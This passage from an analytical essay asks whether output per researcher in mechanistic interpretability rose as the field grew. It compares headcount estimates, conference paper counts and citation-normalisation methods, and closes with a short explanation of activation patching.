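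Universities are probably the largest gap in McAleese's list, which labels only two academic groups as interpretability, those of David Bau and Max Tegmark. It omits Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University, who works on the internals of language models. In a 2024 forum thread about an older estimate of 400 people working on AI safety and governance, McAleese said he suspected that academic AI safety had grown faster than the new organisations he was counting. If he was right, his list understates both the number of researchers and its growth. Dividing all interpretability papers by the staff on the list would then make output per researcher appear to rise more than it did, or fall less.

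### Other estimates for 2025

For December 2024 to November 2025, Arb Research divided technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and estimated a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of them. Fourteen of the agendas involve looking inside models.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (finding circuits and testing what they do) | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (mainly sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 |
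| Causal abstractions (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) | 10–30 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training) | 10–30 |
| Monitoring concepts (finding internal signs of ideas such as deception) | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Eight others | 154–424 |
| Sum of all fourteen | 384–934 |

The sum is too high as a headcount because the same person can appear under several agendas. Nanda is listed under both model diffing and lie detectors, and Atticus Geiger under both reverse engineering and causal abstractions. The first four rows are closest to mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense and add up to 170–360, still with some double counting. Arb Research also warns that the team spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The previous year's review gave a range of 1–10 for Dovetail when the real figure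 was two, so such a range may give only a rough idea of the true number.

Comparing successive editions does not give a growth rate either. Reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and the number of links in the review rose from around 300 to around 800. Arb Research attributes the increase both to looking harder and to a bigger field. The team also redrew the agendas between editions, so an agenda's range in one year may have no counterpart in the next.

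Arb Research estimates that AI safety research grew by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21%. That is too low for interpretability. The combined headcount of McAleese's ten interpretability organisations grew by about 32% a year between 2021 and 2025, even with each organisation's size held constant, the method that gives slower growth.

Wiblin's description of growth from a "handful" to "hundreds" is even rougher. In the interview itself, Nanda said the field had fairly recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". He hires and trains people in the field, so he is well placed to judge, but he didn't say whether he meant full-time researchers or everyone who takes part.

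The three rough figures for 2025 are 122 FTEs on McAleese's list, about 200 people according to Nanda, and 170–360 FTEs for the stricter agendas in Arb Research's survey. They are compatible, given how many people McAleese leaves out. If the true number were near 200, McAleese's list would include about three fifths of it. Missing the same share every year would not distort the trend, but that share has probably changed as universities took up the subject.

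### Who counts as "mechanistic"

All these counts depend on a decision about which research belongs to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of the label in use:

- In the narrow technical sense, the research must make a claim about cause, showing that some part of the network produces the behaviour.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies.
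- In the narrow cultural sense, the term refers to a particular community of researchers, many of them connected with AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Nanda's definition, "using the internals of a model to understand it", is close to the broad technical sense. The ablations that Olsson and colleagues ran on induction heads count under both the broad and narrow senses, because switching a head off tests what it causes. A probe that recognises harmful requests may only detect a pattern that correlates with them, so the people who train it might not count under the narrow sense. Arb Research lists 60–150 FTEs working on monitoring concepts and lie detectors, some of them also listed under other agendas. Including or excluding that group could change the 2025 headcount by as much as the total number of people on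 McAleese's interpretability list.

The two technical senses differ by method, but the narrow cultural sense can separate people who do the same work. Researchers in natural language processing were already studying the insides of language models before the newer community formed around the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the two as parallel communities and explain why the older one has come to accept the broad use of the label. Someone who has studied model internals since 2019 but starts calling the work mechanistic in 2024 would look like a newcomer. This relabelling raises the headcount without anyone new joining the field, and it also affects the count of papers.

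The choice of definition also changes the growth rate, because it changes the size of the field in the first year. In a hypothetical case where the new community grows from 10 people to 200 and the older one doubles from 200 to 400, counting only the new community gives 20-fold growth, while counting both gives less than threefold growth, from 210 to 600. Either count could be a sensible denominator as long as the output comes from the same people. Dividing everyone's papers by the new community alone would overstate output per researcher by far more in 2020 than in 2025, so productivity could seem to collapse even if each person's output never changed.

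Even for the narrower community, growth since 2020 is very uncertain. If "a handful" means between 5 and 15 people, and the 2025 figure is between 122 and 360, the field grew somewhere between 8-fold and 72-fold. If its output had grown 25-fold over the same years, output per researcher could have tripled or fallen to about a third.

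## Did each researcher write more papers, or publish them in different places?

The available counts of mechanistic interpretability papers all rose steeply after 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. Three of the conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language and CVPR covers computer vision. Software extracted key phrases from each paper and merged different wordings of a topic under one label. The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

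The conferences also grew, from 12,121 accepted papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, but the share of papers labelled mechanistic interpretability still rose from about 0.11% to 0.51%. The number of these papers rose by a factor of 7.7 over those two years, compared with 3.9 for papers with "language model" among their key phrases.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", the wider subject, roughly doubled over the same period, from 934 to 1,963. The counts for mechanistic interpretability are uncertain because they add up to 35, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also mention only 24 results for the phrase in April 2025.

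The mechanistic interpretability workshop received 143 submissions in July 2024, 320 in December 2025 and 801 in July 2026. These figures include rejected papers, and AI writing tools probably account for part of the increase from 2025 to 2026.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, introduces a public tracker of safety papers. Its makers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety and put 657 of those under interpretability, the largest of 17 categories. If interpretability had made up 28% of safety papers every year, as it did overall, it would have had about 29 papers in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 210 in 2025. These estimates are rough, because interpretability did not become the largest category until 2023.

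| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers labelled mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| Web of Science results for the phrase | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Submissions to the workshop | – | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| All AI safety papers, three conferences | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 (before NeurIPS) |
| All accepted papers, five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | – |

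The number of AI safety papers grew 7.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, almost as much as the number labelled mechanistic interpretability. Something that affected all of AI safety, such as a general move towards academic conferences, could therefore explain much of the rise.

Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 papers labelled mechanistic interpretability in 2025, while the tracker has roughly 210 under its broader heading. The two projects' totals of accepted papers agree to within about 1% for the three conferences they both cover, so the difference must come mainly from how each project sorts papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's 100 papers come from a single label, which can miss many relevant papers. They found about 595 papers in 2025 with the exact label "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward), but about 1,202 once they added related labels such as "deep reinforcement learning".

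### Papers per full-time researcher

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten interpretability organisations, which had a combined 122 full-time equivalents in 2025. The 2023 total is 65 if each organisation has been its present size since it was founded, or 28.5 if each grew steadily from one person. Dividing the number of labelled papers in each year by these two estimates of staff gives the following numbers of papers per full-time equivalent.

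| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers labelled mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.7 times |
| FTEs, present size throughout | 65 | 122 | 122 | 1.9 times |
| Papers per FTE, present size throughout | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 4.1 times |
| FTEs, steady growth | 28.5 | 53 | 122 | 4.3 times |
| Papers per FTE, steady growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.8 times |

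Papers per FTE rose in both headcount series, almost entirely between 2024 and 2025. The larger increase is less reliable because its series holds headcount at 122 from 2024 to 2025, so the whole rise from 27 papers to 100 counts as a productivity gain. The series with steady headcount growth also fit the outside checks better. It gives a 1.8-fold gain in papers per FTE, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 1.4 and would mean increasing returns.

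One possible correction is to divide by the growth of the conferences, which accepted 1.63 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. This reduces the 4.1-fold gain to 2.5-fold and the 1.8-fold gain to 1.1-fold.

Whether to make this correction depends on why the conferences grew. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, general acceptance rates at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences seem to have grown mostly because they received more submissions. If the extra submissions came from extra people, the typical machine learning researcher was writing no more papers than before, and 1.8 would be the better figure. If the same people were each submitting 63% more papers, interpretability researchers were probably doing so too, for reasons unrelated to the growth of their own field, and 1.1 would be the better figure. A count of the different people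 who submitted papers each year would show which explanation is closer.

Publication delays affect the result less. Conferences publish papers several months after submission, so part of the work behind the 2025 papers took place in 2024. Dividing each year's papers by the previous year's headcount gives gains of 3.6 and 1.9, close to the original figures.

The starting figure of 13 papers is a bigger weakness. If reviewers had accepted four more labelled papers in 2023, the gain under steady growth would have been 1.4 instead of 1.8.

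### Papers from outside the organisations

Both series count papers by researchers anywhere but divide by the staff of only ten organisations. This would matter little if the ten had always written the same share of the papers, but for AI safety as a whole, the share from known organisations fell sharply.

The tracker's makers searched the text of safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then had a language model check whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention.

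| Safety papers at the three conferences | 2019 | 2026 (before NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to a listed organisation, programme or funder | 5 | 150 |
| No connection found | 4 | 804 |
| Total checked | 9 | 954 |

The number of papers connected to the listed organisations grew 30-fold, while the number without a connection grew about 200-fold. Dividing all the safety papers by the staff of the listed organisations would therefore make the growth in papers per person about 3.5 times too high. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the overall pattern, but the size of the shift is uncertain because the starting year had only nine papers.

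The same thing could easily have happened in interpretability. If the ten organisations grew steadily and their share of the labelled papers fell from 50% in 2023 to 28% in 2025, their own papers per FTE would not have risen. If they had been their present size throughout, their share would have had to fall from 50% to about 12% to cancel the gain. Neither share is known, but a drop from 50% to 28% in two years is plausible, given that the connected share of all safety papers fell from 56% to 16% in seven years.

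Anthropic distorts the ratio in the opposite direction. It accounts for 40 of the 122 FTEs, about a third of the denominator, but it publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, so a count of conference papers misses that work. The tracker lists 51 papers with any Anthropic co-author across every safety topic and all eight years.

The number of different people listed as authors on the papers is a better denominator. If 60 people wrote the 13 papers of 2023 and 460 wrote the 100 papers of 2025 (invented figures), papers per person stayed at about 0.22. This count would include everyone who wrote the papers, whoever employed them, and no one else. It would still leave out anyone who published only on the web, which was a much larger omission in the field's early years.

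### How publishing moved

Much of the field's best-known early work appeared in Distill and, after Distill's hiatus, on Anthropic's website, rather than at conferences. Other researchers wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, fewer than three papers a year had the label "mechanistic interpretability" before 2022. By the end of 2022, the field had already produced its account of circuits in a vision model, its analysis of small transformers and its study of induction heads. A measure of growth that starts from labelled conference papers in 2020 or 2021 would therefore have a baseline close to zero.

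Researchers had reasons to publish on forums. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Publish or perish*, a former neuroscientist argued that waiting for peer review slows the exchange of ideas enormously. He wrote that experts discuss journal articles in private but posts in public, where everyone can learn from the analysis. On the Alignment Forum, where the post also appears, one commenter argued that a lot of important technical work is hard to explain to people outside a subfield. Another replied that people wrote poor forum posts when a little more clarity would have let them reach academic readers much more easily.

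Advocates of a middle course wanted the better posts to go on arXiv, the free server where most machine learning researchers put preprints (papers released before peer review). They argued that more people would read the work and build on it, and that the citations would attract still more readers. This could take less than an hour if a post already looked like a paper, but Nanda had trouble when he submitted a PDF of his forum post on grokking, in which a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post, and later rejected a version he had paid someone to format as a paper.

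Rewriting a post as a paper could take much more work. One conceptual post about AI safety took perhaps 20 hours to write, not counting the earlier reading and thinking. Turning it into a paper took its first author another 89 hours and a colleague at least 20 more. Some of that time went on text, figures and references that improved the argument, and some went on margins and a more scholarly style, which didn't improve it. While authors spend weeks on such conversions, they can publish more papers even as they produce fewer new findings.

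Machine learning workshops generally let authors submit the same work to a main conference later, so one study can appear as a forum post, then a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. The number of papers a workshop accepts also depends partly on practical decisions. The 2026 edition of the interpretability workshop had space for only about 200 posters, and its organisers accepted other good papers as virtual posters. Comparing the number of accepted papers across its editions would mix the effect of that decision with the growth of the field.

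### Relabelling and smaller papers

Relabelling older work as mechanistic can inflate the counts of both papers and researchers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of probing, an older technique that people now often class as mechanistic. They warn that many people doing relevant work may not know the term. A search for the term would miss those people.

Khanbayov and Kurban's figures are some evidence that mechanistic interpretability didn't grow just because researchers renamed their work. Their separate label "interpretability" also grew, to 4.4 times its 2022 level, and they found no similar topic that shrank as mechanistic interpretability expanded. If researchers had only switched labels, the older one would probably have declined. But some could have switched while even more newcomers took up the older label.

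If papers per FTE had stayed level under steady growth, there would have been about 23 papers in 2023 to match the 100 in 2025, but 13 had the label. Ten similar papers under other names, among the more than 12,000 that the conferences accepted in 2023, would remove the whole 1.8-fold gain, as long as no similar papers went unlabelled in 2025. With the higher headcount for 2023, about 40 such papers would be needed.

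Researchers can also publish more papers by dividing their work into smaller pieces. An essay on a company's website has no page limit, and Olsson and colleagues put all their experiments on induction heads into a single paper. A team writing for conferences might have made three papers from the same material. I know of no count of how often interpretability researchers split their work.

Some publishers have begun to limit how much one person can submit. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has announced a yearly limit for each author, under which a paper counts for less if it has more co-authors. An author may submit two papers a year if they write them all alone, or nine if every paper has nine authors. This discourages people from splitting their work into more papers, but it also encourages them to add co-authors, which would raise the number of papers each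 person signs.

### How a count can triple with no new work

Suppose a research community completes twelve studies in 2022 and twelve equally good ones in 2025. In 2022, it publishes four as conference papers labelled mechanistic interpretability, three as conference papers under other names, and five only on forums or company websites. A search of conferences and workshops for the label finds four of that year's twelve studies.

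By 2025 the authors have changed their habits.

| Change by 2025 | Papers added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed yet | – | 4 |
| Authors send three of the five web-only studies to conferences, with the label | 3 | 7 |
| Authors of two of the three unlabelled papers adopt the label | 2 | 9 |
| Authors split two of the studies into two papers each | 2 | 11 |
| One paper also appears at a workshop, and the search counts both versions | 1 | 12 |

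The count has tripled, so measured output per person has tripled too if the same number of people did the work. The 2025 count happens to equal the true number of studies, but it includes only nine of them, plus three extra papers.

If the community had tripled over those years and still completed only twelve studies, the same search would show constant papers per person, even though each researcher was completing a third as many studies as before.

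### Counting each study once

Duplicates are the simplest distortion to remove. Anyone counting papers can keep one record per study, attach every version to it and date it by the earliest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* would then count toward 2024 instead of 2026, the year of its preprint. Many entries on LessWrong's page *Interpretability (ML & AI)* already link to another version of the work. For example, its May 2023 entry for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* links to a preprint.

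Matching by title alone would miss some pairs. The safety tracker failed to retrieve the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions. Comparing author lists and abstracts as well should catch most of these.

Removing duplicates doesn't correct for relabelling. To do that, researchers have to choose a set of publications in advance and judge every paper by its content, whatever its authors call it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, built a suitable kind of collection for AI in general, with 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They took the conferences from an existing ranking and the paper records from open databases, so other researchers could rebuild the set. But they compare five-year periods, and nearly all of mechanistic interpretability's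 growth would fall inside the last one, so a study of this field would need to compare single years.

The safety tracker used a language model to sort more than 55,000 papers, which shows that sorting by content is feasible. Its categories do not fit this question, though. The model first separated AI safety papers from a neighbouring class that included explainable AI, so a paper that explains a circuit without mentioning safety could land outside the interpretability heading. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and they publish their instructions and the model's reasoning on each paper so that others can check. Anyone adapting the method could have a model judge whether each paper identifies internal parts of a network and shows how they work together, then have people judge a few hundred of the same papers to find the model's error rate. The error rate for each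 year matters most, because if the model overlooks older papers that use older vocabulary, the count will have the same distortion that sorting by content was meant to remove.

Grouping papers by which ones cite each other avoids relying on the words they use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looking for clusters that contained a substantial amount of interpretability work. Such clusters may not match the field's boundaries. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a survey by Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters in AI alignment research, one of which includes interpretability along with training language models to behave as intended and research on supervising AI systems. Counting every paper in a cluster like that would tell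 us little about interpretability.

Citations can also be used to find papers, but the results depend on the starting set. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum user started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model decide which were about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. Its maker warns that it favours work close to the original 350, probably misses papers, especially from 2020 and 2021, and underrepresents blog posts. If it misses a larger share of early work than of recent work, it will exaggerate growth.

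Blog posts need a separate search. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of research on the safety of highly capable AI, was compiled by asking organisations what they had produced and taking references from review articles. Asking is slow, but it can turn up work that no academic database contains. A Google DeepMind researcher reported that an automated tally of AI companies' safety papers, which relied instead on words in titles and links on company websites, had missed about half of his team's mechanistic interpretability output. It had also counted one of Anthropic's informal updates as a paper, because it was labelled as one on Anthropic's website, while leaving out DeepMind posts that he considered just as good.

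A count of posts needs a rule about what qualifies, because LessWrong's interpretability page lists experiments alongside a summary of Chris Olah's views on AI safety and an essay criticizing most arguments for doing interpretability. A reasonable rule would include any post that reports a new experiment, method or mathematical result, whatever its length, and exclude opinion pieces, tutorials and summaries. The people applying the rule should not see where or when each item appeared, so that they judge forum posts and conference papers by the same standard.

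The hardest distortion to correct for is the splitting of one study into several papers. Raters could group papers by the same team that use the same models and methods to answer one question, and count each group as one study. They will disagree about some cases, so two people should sort the same sample separately to measure how far the totals can be trusted. Raters would also have to apply the rule to long web essays, some of which contain several studies.

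The work would be manageable if a team sampled three years, say 2021, 2023 and 2025, instead of all six. For the invented community, a team that found every post and recognised both split studies would count twelve studies in both 2022 and 2025. For the real field, the team would also have the names of everyone who wrote the studies, so it could count researchers from the same papers.

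## Do citations and reuse show that each researcher's work counted for more?

Even a complete count of studies would give the same weight to one that fifty teams built on and one that nobody read. Citations are the usual way to tell them apart, since a paper with hundreds of citations has probably affected more people's work than a paper with none. But nobody appears to have published yearly citations per mechanistic interpretability researcher, and dividing the field's citations by its headcount would be misleading.

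### Why raw citation counts mislead

How many citations a paper gets depends on how many later papers there are to cite it. If a field's papers cited only one another, then

average citations in the following year = (next year's papers ÷ this year's papers) × references each new paper makes to this year's papers

Average citations per paper depend on how fast a field is growing, so they can rise even if the work is no better. Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 13 papers from 2023, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025 as mechanistic interpretability. If each paper cited three labelled papers from the year before, the 2023 papers would average about 6 citations in the following year and the 2024 papers about 11. If the field then published another 100 papers in 2026, the 2025 papers would average only 3, because the number of papers per year had stopped growing.

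Interpretability papers also draw citations from the rest of machine learning, where the number of references has grown too. Pan, Petersen and colleagues compare this growth to monetary inflation in *The Memory of Science* (2016). They analysed 837 million references from 32.6 million publications and found that the number of references in the natural sciences grew by 5.6% a year between 1965 and 2012, doubling about every twelve years. Scientists were publishing more papers, with longer reference lists. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024).

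Citation inflation has been much faster in machine learning. The number of papers at the five leading AI conferences rose 63% between 2023 and 2025, and at that rate it doubles in under three years. Longer reference lists don't seem to have added to the inflation recently. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that papers at NeurIPS, one of the five, averaged about 61 references in 2022 and 55 in 2024.

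Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations. Li and colleagues found that citations to papers from leading AI conferences peaked for papers published in 2020 and declined for later years, although the number of papers kept rising. They suggest that later papers had not yet had time to gather citations, or that the pandemic had disrupted the exchange of ideas.

Measuring how quickly papers collect citations doesn't automatically solve this. Li and colleagues took papers with at least 25 citations and counted the days each took to reach 25. A paper published a year before the data end qualifies only if it reached 25 within that year, while an older paper could have taken five years. Recent papers may therefore seem to collect citations faster even if the citation rate hasn't changed.

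Citation databases also handle web essays badly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reached a preprint server two years after Anthropic put it on the web. A database might miss the citations it received in between, or credit them to a paper dated 2026, which would then look unusually highly cited for its age. Databases can lack citing papers' references too. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) reports an audit of the open database OpenAlex that sampled up to 500 papers on each of several topics and found between one and four per topic with any references recorded. Any citations the other papers made would be missing from the totals.

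Finally, a few papers receive most of the citations. If twelve papers receive 10 citations each and a thirteenth receives 1,000, the average is 86, which is far from the count of any of them. In a field with so few papers a year, the average could rise or fall severalfold depending on whether one of them became famous.

### Fixed windows, normalised scores and split credit

The simplest correction is a fixed citation window, which counts only the citations each paper receives within, say, two years of its first public version. This gives papers from 2021 and 2023 equal time to be cited, but it doesn't correct for the growing pool of citations. Pan and colleagues used a five-year window and still found that papers from 2000 needed more than 100 citations to be in the top 1% for their year, while 50 had been enough for papers from 1965. The share of natural science papers with no citations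 after five years fell from about 30% for papers published in 1980 to about 10% for those published in 2005.

One can correct for the size of the pool by dividing citations by a measure of it, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) scales citations within research fields by the number of articles published at different times. By a rough version of this method, a citation from the five AI conferences in 2025 would count as about 0.61 of one from 2023.

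Field-normalised citations adjust for both the field's growth and the time papers have had to be cited. Each paper's citations are divided by the average for papers of the same field and year, counted over the same window, so a score of 2 is twice the average. In *Scaling rules in the science system*, van Raan (2007) applied a version of this to 157 Dutch chemistry groups. Average citations differed about 20-fold between their specialities, so comparing raw counts would have put groups in less-cited specialities at a disadvantage. He also removed self-citations, which made up between 16% and 34% of citations for the twelve groups at one university. The share could be much higher in a field with only a handful of researchers, as mechanistic interpretability was in 2020.

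Papers with several authors also need a rule for assigning credit. Full counting gives every author credit for the whole paper, while fractional counting splits the credit among them. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that full counting prevents proper normalisation. Suppose a field has two papers, one by a single author with 5 citations and one by four authors with 15. Dividing by the field average of 10 gives the papers scores of 0.5 and 1.5. Under full counting, the five authors average 1.3, so the field appears to perform 30% above its own average. Fractional counting gives an average of 1.

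This matters because papers by large teams tend to receive more citations than papers by single authors. In *The Scaling Relationship between Citation-Based Performance and Scientific Collaboration in Natural Sciences*, Ronda-Pupo and Katz (2015) found a median of 10 citations for co-authored papers and 4 for papers with one author. They also found that a subfield with twice as many papers received about 2.3 times as many citations, or about 14% more per paper, so large subfields may receive more citations per paper partly because of their size.

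The following invented field shows how much the corrections can change. Each paper has a two-year window.

| | Papers from 2021 | Papers from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 100 |
| Papers | 10 | 50 |
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4 |
| Citations per paper | 12 | 24 |
| Average for all machine learning papers | 8 | 20 |
| Citations per researcher, full counting | 12 | 48 |
| Citations per researcher, fractional counting | 6 | 12 |
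| Normalised score per paper | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Normalised credit per researcher, fractional counting | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Each researcher's citation credit fell by 20% from 2021 to 2023 after normalising for the faster growth in citations to the average machine learning paper. Without normalisation, the field's citations per researcher doubled from 6 to 12, and adding up the citations on people's publication lists gives a fourfold rise.

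We need to compare citations to mechanistic interpretability papers with citations to a broader group, such as all papers at the same conferences. If we compared them with the average for mechanistic interpretability papers, the field's average score would be exactly 1 every year, and the normalised credit per researcher would equal the number of papers per researcher. With the broader group, a rising score would show that interpretability had gained attention relative to the rest of machine learning, which could be because the work got better or because the subject became fashionable.

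### How language researchers used interpretability work

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of how people use interpretability research. Critics had complained that this research had little effect on how people build language systems, so the team set out to measure its influence on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language.

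The citation network contains 185,384 publications. It includes every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, along with the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them. A classifier sorted the cited and citing papers by topic, using their titles and abstracts. It distinguished interpretability from other topics with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets, so some of the results below depend on imperfect labels.

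The team also surveyed 138 people in the NLP community between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They then read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers and sorted them by theme. The papers were the 50 most-cited on interpretability, the 50 most-cited on other topics, and 456 from outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers.

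Mosbach and colleagues used the citation success index to keep a few famous papers from dominating the results. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another group in the same year. A paper with 5,000 citations affects only the comparisons that include it. Among papers from 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than one on machine translation 57% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models scored higher than interpretability that year.

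Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, but the same was true of other subjects, so this doesn't show that interpretability was unusually influential. Semantic Scholar, the database the team used, automatically labels whether a paper cites an earlier one for background, for its methods or to compare results. Influential interpretability papers were cited mostly for background, while famous papers on other topics, many of which introduced popular datasets or models, were cited mostly for their methods.

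Among papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on interpretability work, more than a third proposed new methods, for example for reducing bias. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential NLP research acknowledged interpretability findings but was probably not driven by them.

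In the survey, 60% of respondents outside interpretability said the field had given them research ideas, and only 9 of all 138 respondents said it did not affect their work. Most thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. Interpretability researchers rated the field's effect on progress lower than outsiders did. The team suggests that insiders may be judging the average paper, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

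Both views could be right, but they have different implications for output per researcher. If nearly all the value comes from a few outstanding papers, a field with ten times as many people would have to produce about ten times as many of those papers to keep output per researcher steady. If it didn't, output per researcher would fall even if the typical paper stayed just as good.

The study can't show whether that happened in mechanistic interpretability. It covers any research that seeks a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work, including tests of a model's errors that never look inside it. The starting papers end in 2023, just as sparse autoencoders were arriving, and exclude those at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They also exclude forum posts and Anthropic's essays, and Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left out influential work. The study also gives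 no figures per researcher. Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, but we would need to know how many people wrote them to say whether each person had more influence.

### From mentions to dependence

Background citations can make a paper look important to work that would have gone ahead without it. Reuse is a stricter measure, because it includes only later work that depends on an earlier result. The papers that cite research on induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated text, could fall into three groups:

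- One mentions them in its introduction as an example of a mechanism that researchers have found.
- Another proposes a different explanation of how models learn from earlier text, and compares its predictions with those of the induction-head account.
- A third switches off every induction head in a model to see whether it can still complete a new kind of sequence, like the 2025 study of hierarchical structure.

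Only the third depends on the earlier discovery. A useful test is whether the researchers could have done the same study with about the same resources without the earlier result. A study can also depend on earlier methods, so one that trained a sparse autoencoder would count as depending on the work that developed the technique.

People would have to sort some citations by hand, because the deciding evidence is usually in a paper's methods section. A language model could then sort the rest. As a precedent, *Position* (2026) used a language model to answer questions about papers on interpretability and explainability, including whether a paper claimed to compare itself with existing methods and whether it was mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Judging whether a study depended on earlier work would be harder, since authors seldom say that their study would have been impossible without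 someone else's.

Rangarajan and Krishnan propose that NeurIPS require authors to name the three earlier papers without which readers could not understand or evaluate their own. They want to stop authors from padding their reference lists, but researchers could also use the answers to see which earlier work each paper depended on, without having to reconstruct it. Authors might still name famous papers and leave out less famous ones that they relied on more.

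Citations don't record every dependence. People may use a software library without citing it, or rediscover something that another community already knew, which can easily happen between the two parallel interpretability communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. One could take a starting list of papers from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which built a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms to help an AI system propose and run experiments.

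### Measuring recent reuse

If newcomers help one another, researchers should often be building on what others have just found. One way to measure this is

recent-reuse share = papers that depend on a result from the field less than two years old ÷ all the field's papers that year

The share of papers that depend on a recent result can rise mostly because of one team's work. Suppose the share rises from 6 of 20 papers in 2023 to 70 of 100 in 2025, but 50 of those 70 use the same set of autoencoders. Other researchers' results may be reused no more than before. A second measure would help show this. It is the number of different results that at least one outside team reused within two years, divided by the number of researchers in the year those results appeared. If 20 researchers produced 8 such results in 2021 and 100 produced 20 in 2023, the total more than doubled, but the number per researcher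 fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

The other weakness is that almost everything in a young field is recent. If a field's output doubles every year, about 75% of its earlier results are less than two years old, so choosing earlier results at random would give a recent-reuse share of about 75%. If output instead stayed constant, the share after five years would be 40%. A falling share might therefore mean only that growth had slowed, so the actual share needs to be compared with the share expected from random choice.

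Citation counts should be adjusted for the growing pool of citing papers, but the same adjustment to reuse counts may remove some of the effect we're looking for. Suppose that a method saves each team that uses it one month of work. It saves 10 months if 10 teams use it and 100 months if 100 teams do, with no extra work from its inventors. A larger field could produce more per person in this way, and dividing by the number of possible users would remove that gain from the measure. Total time saved per researcher would be a better measure, but a count of dependent papers gives only the number of users, so someone would have to ask them how much time they saved.

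### Two lines of work

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to find which part of the model causes its answer. For example, a model might complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris".

1. A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence and saves its activations.
2. She runs it on the Louvre sentence, but replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one from the Colosseum run.
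3. She checks whether the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome".

If it does, the activation at that point carried information about which city to name. Repeating the swap at every layer and word maps where the model handles that information.

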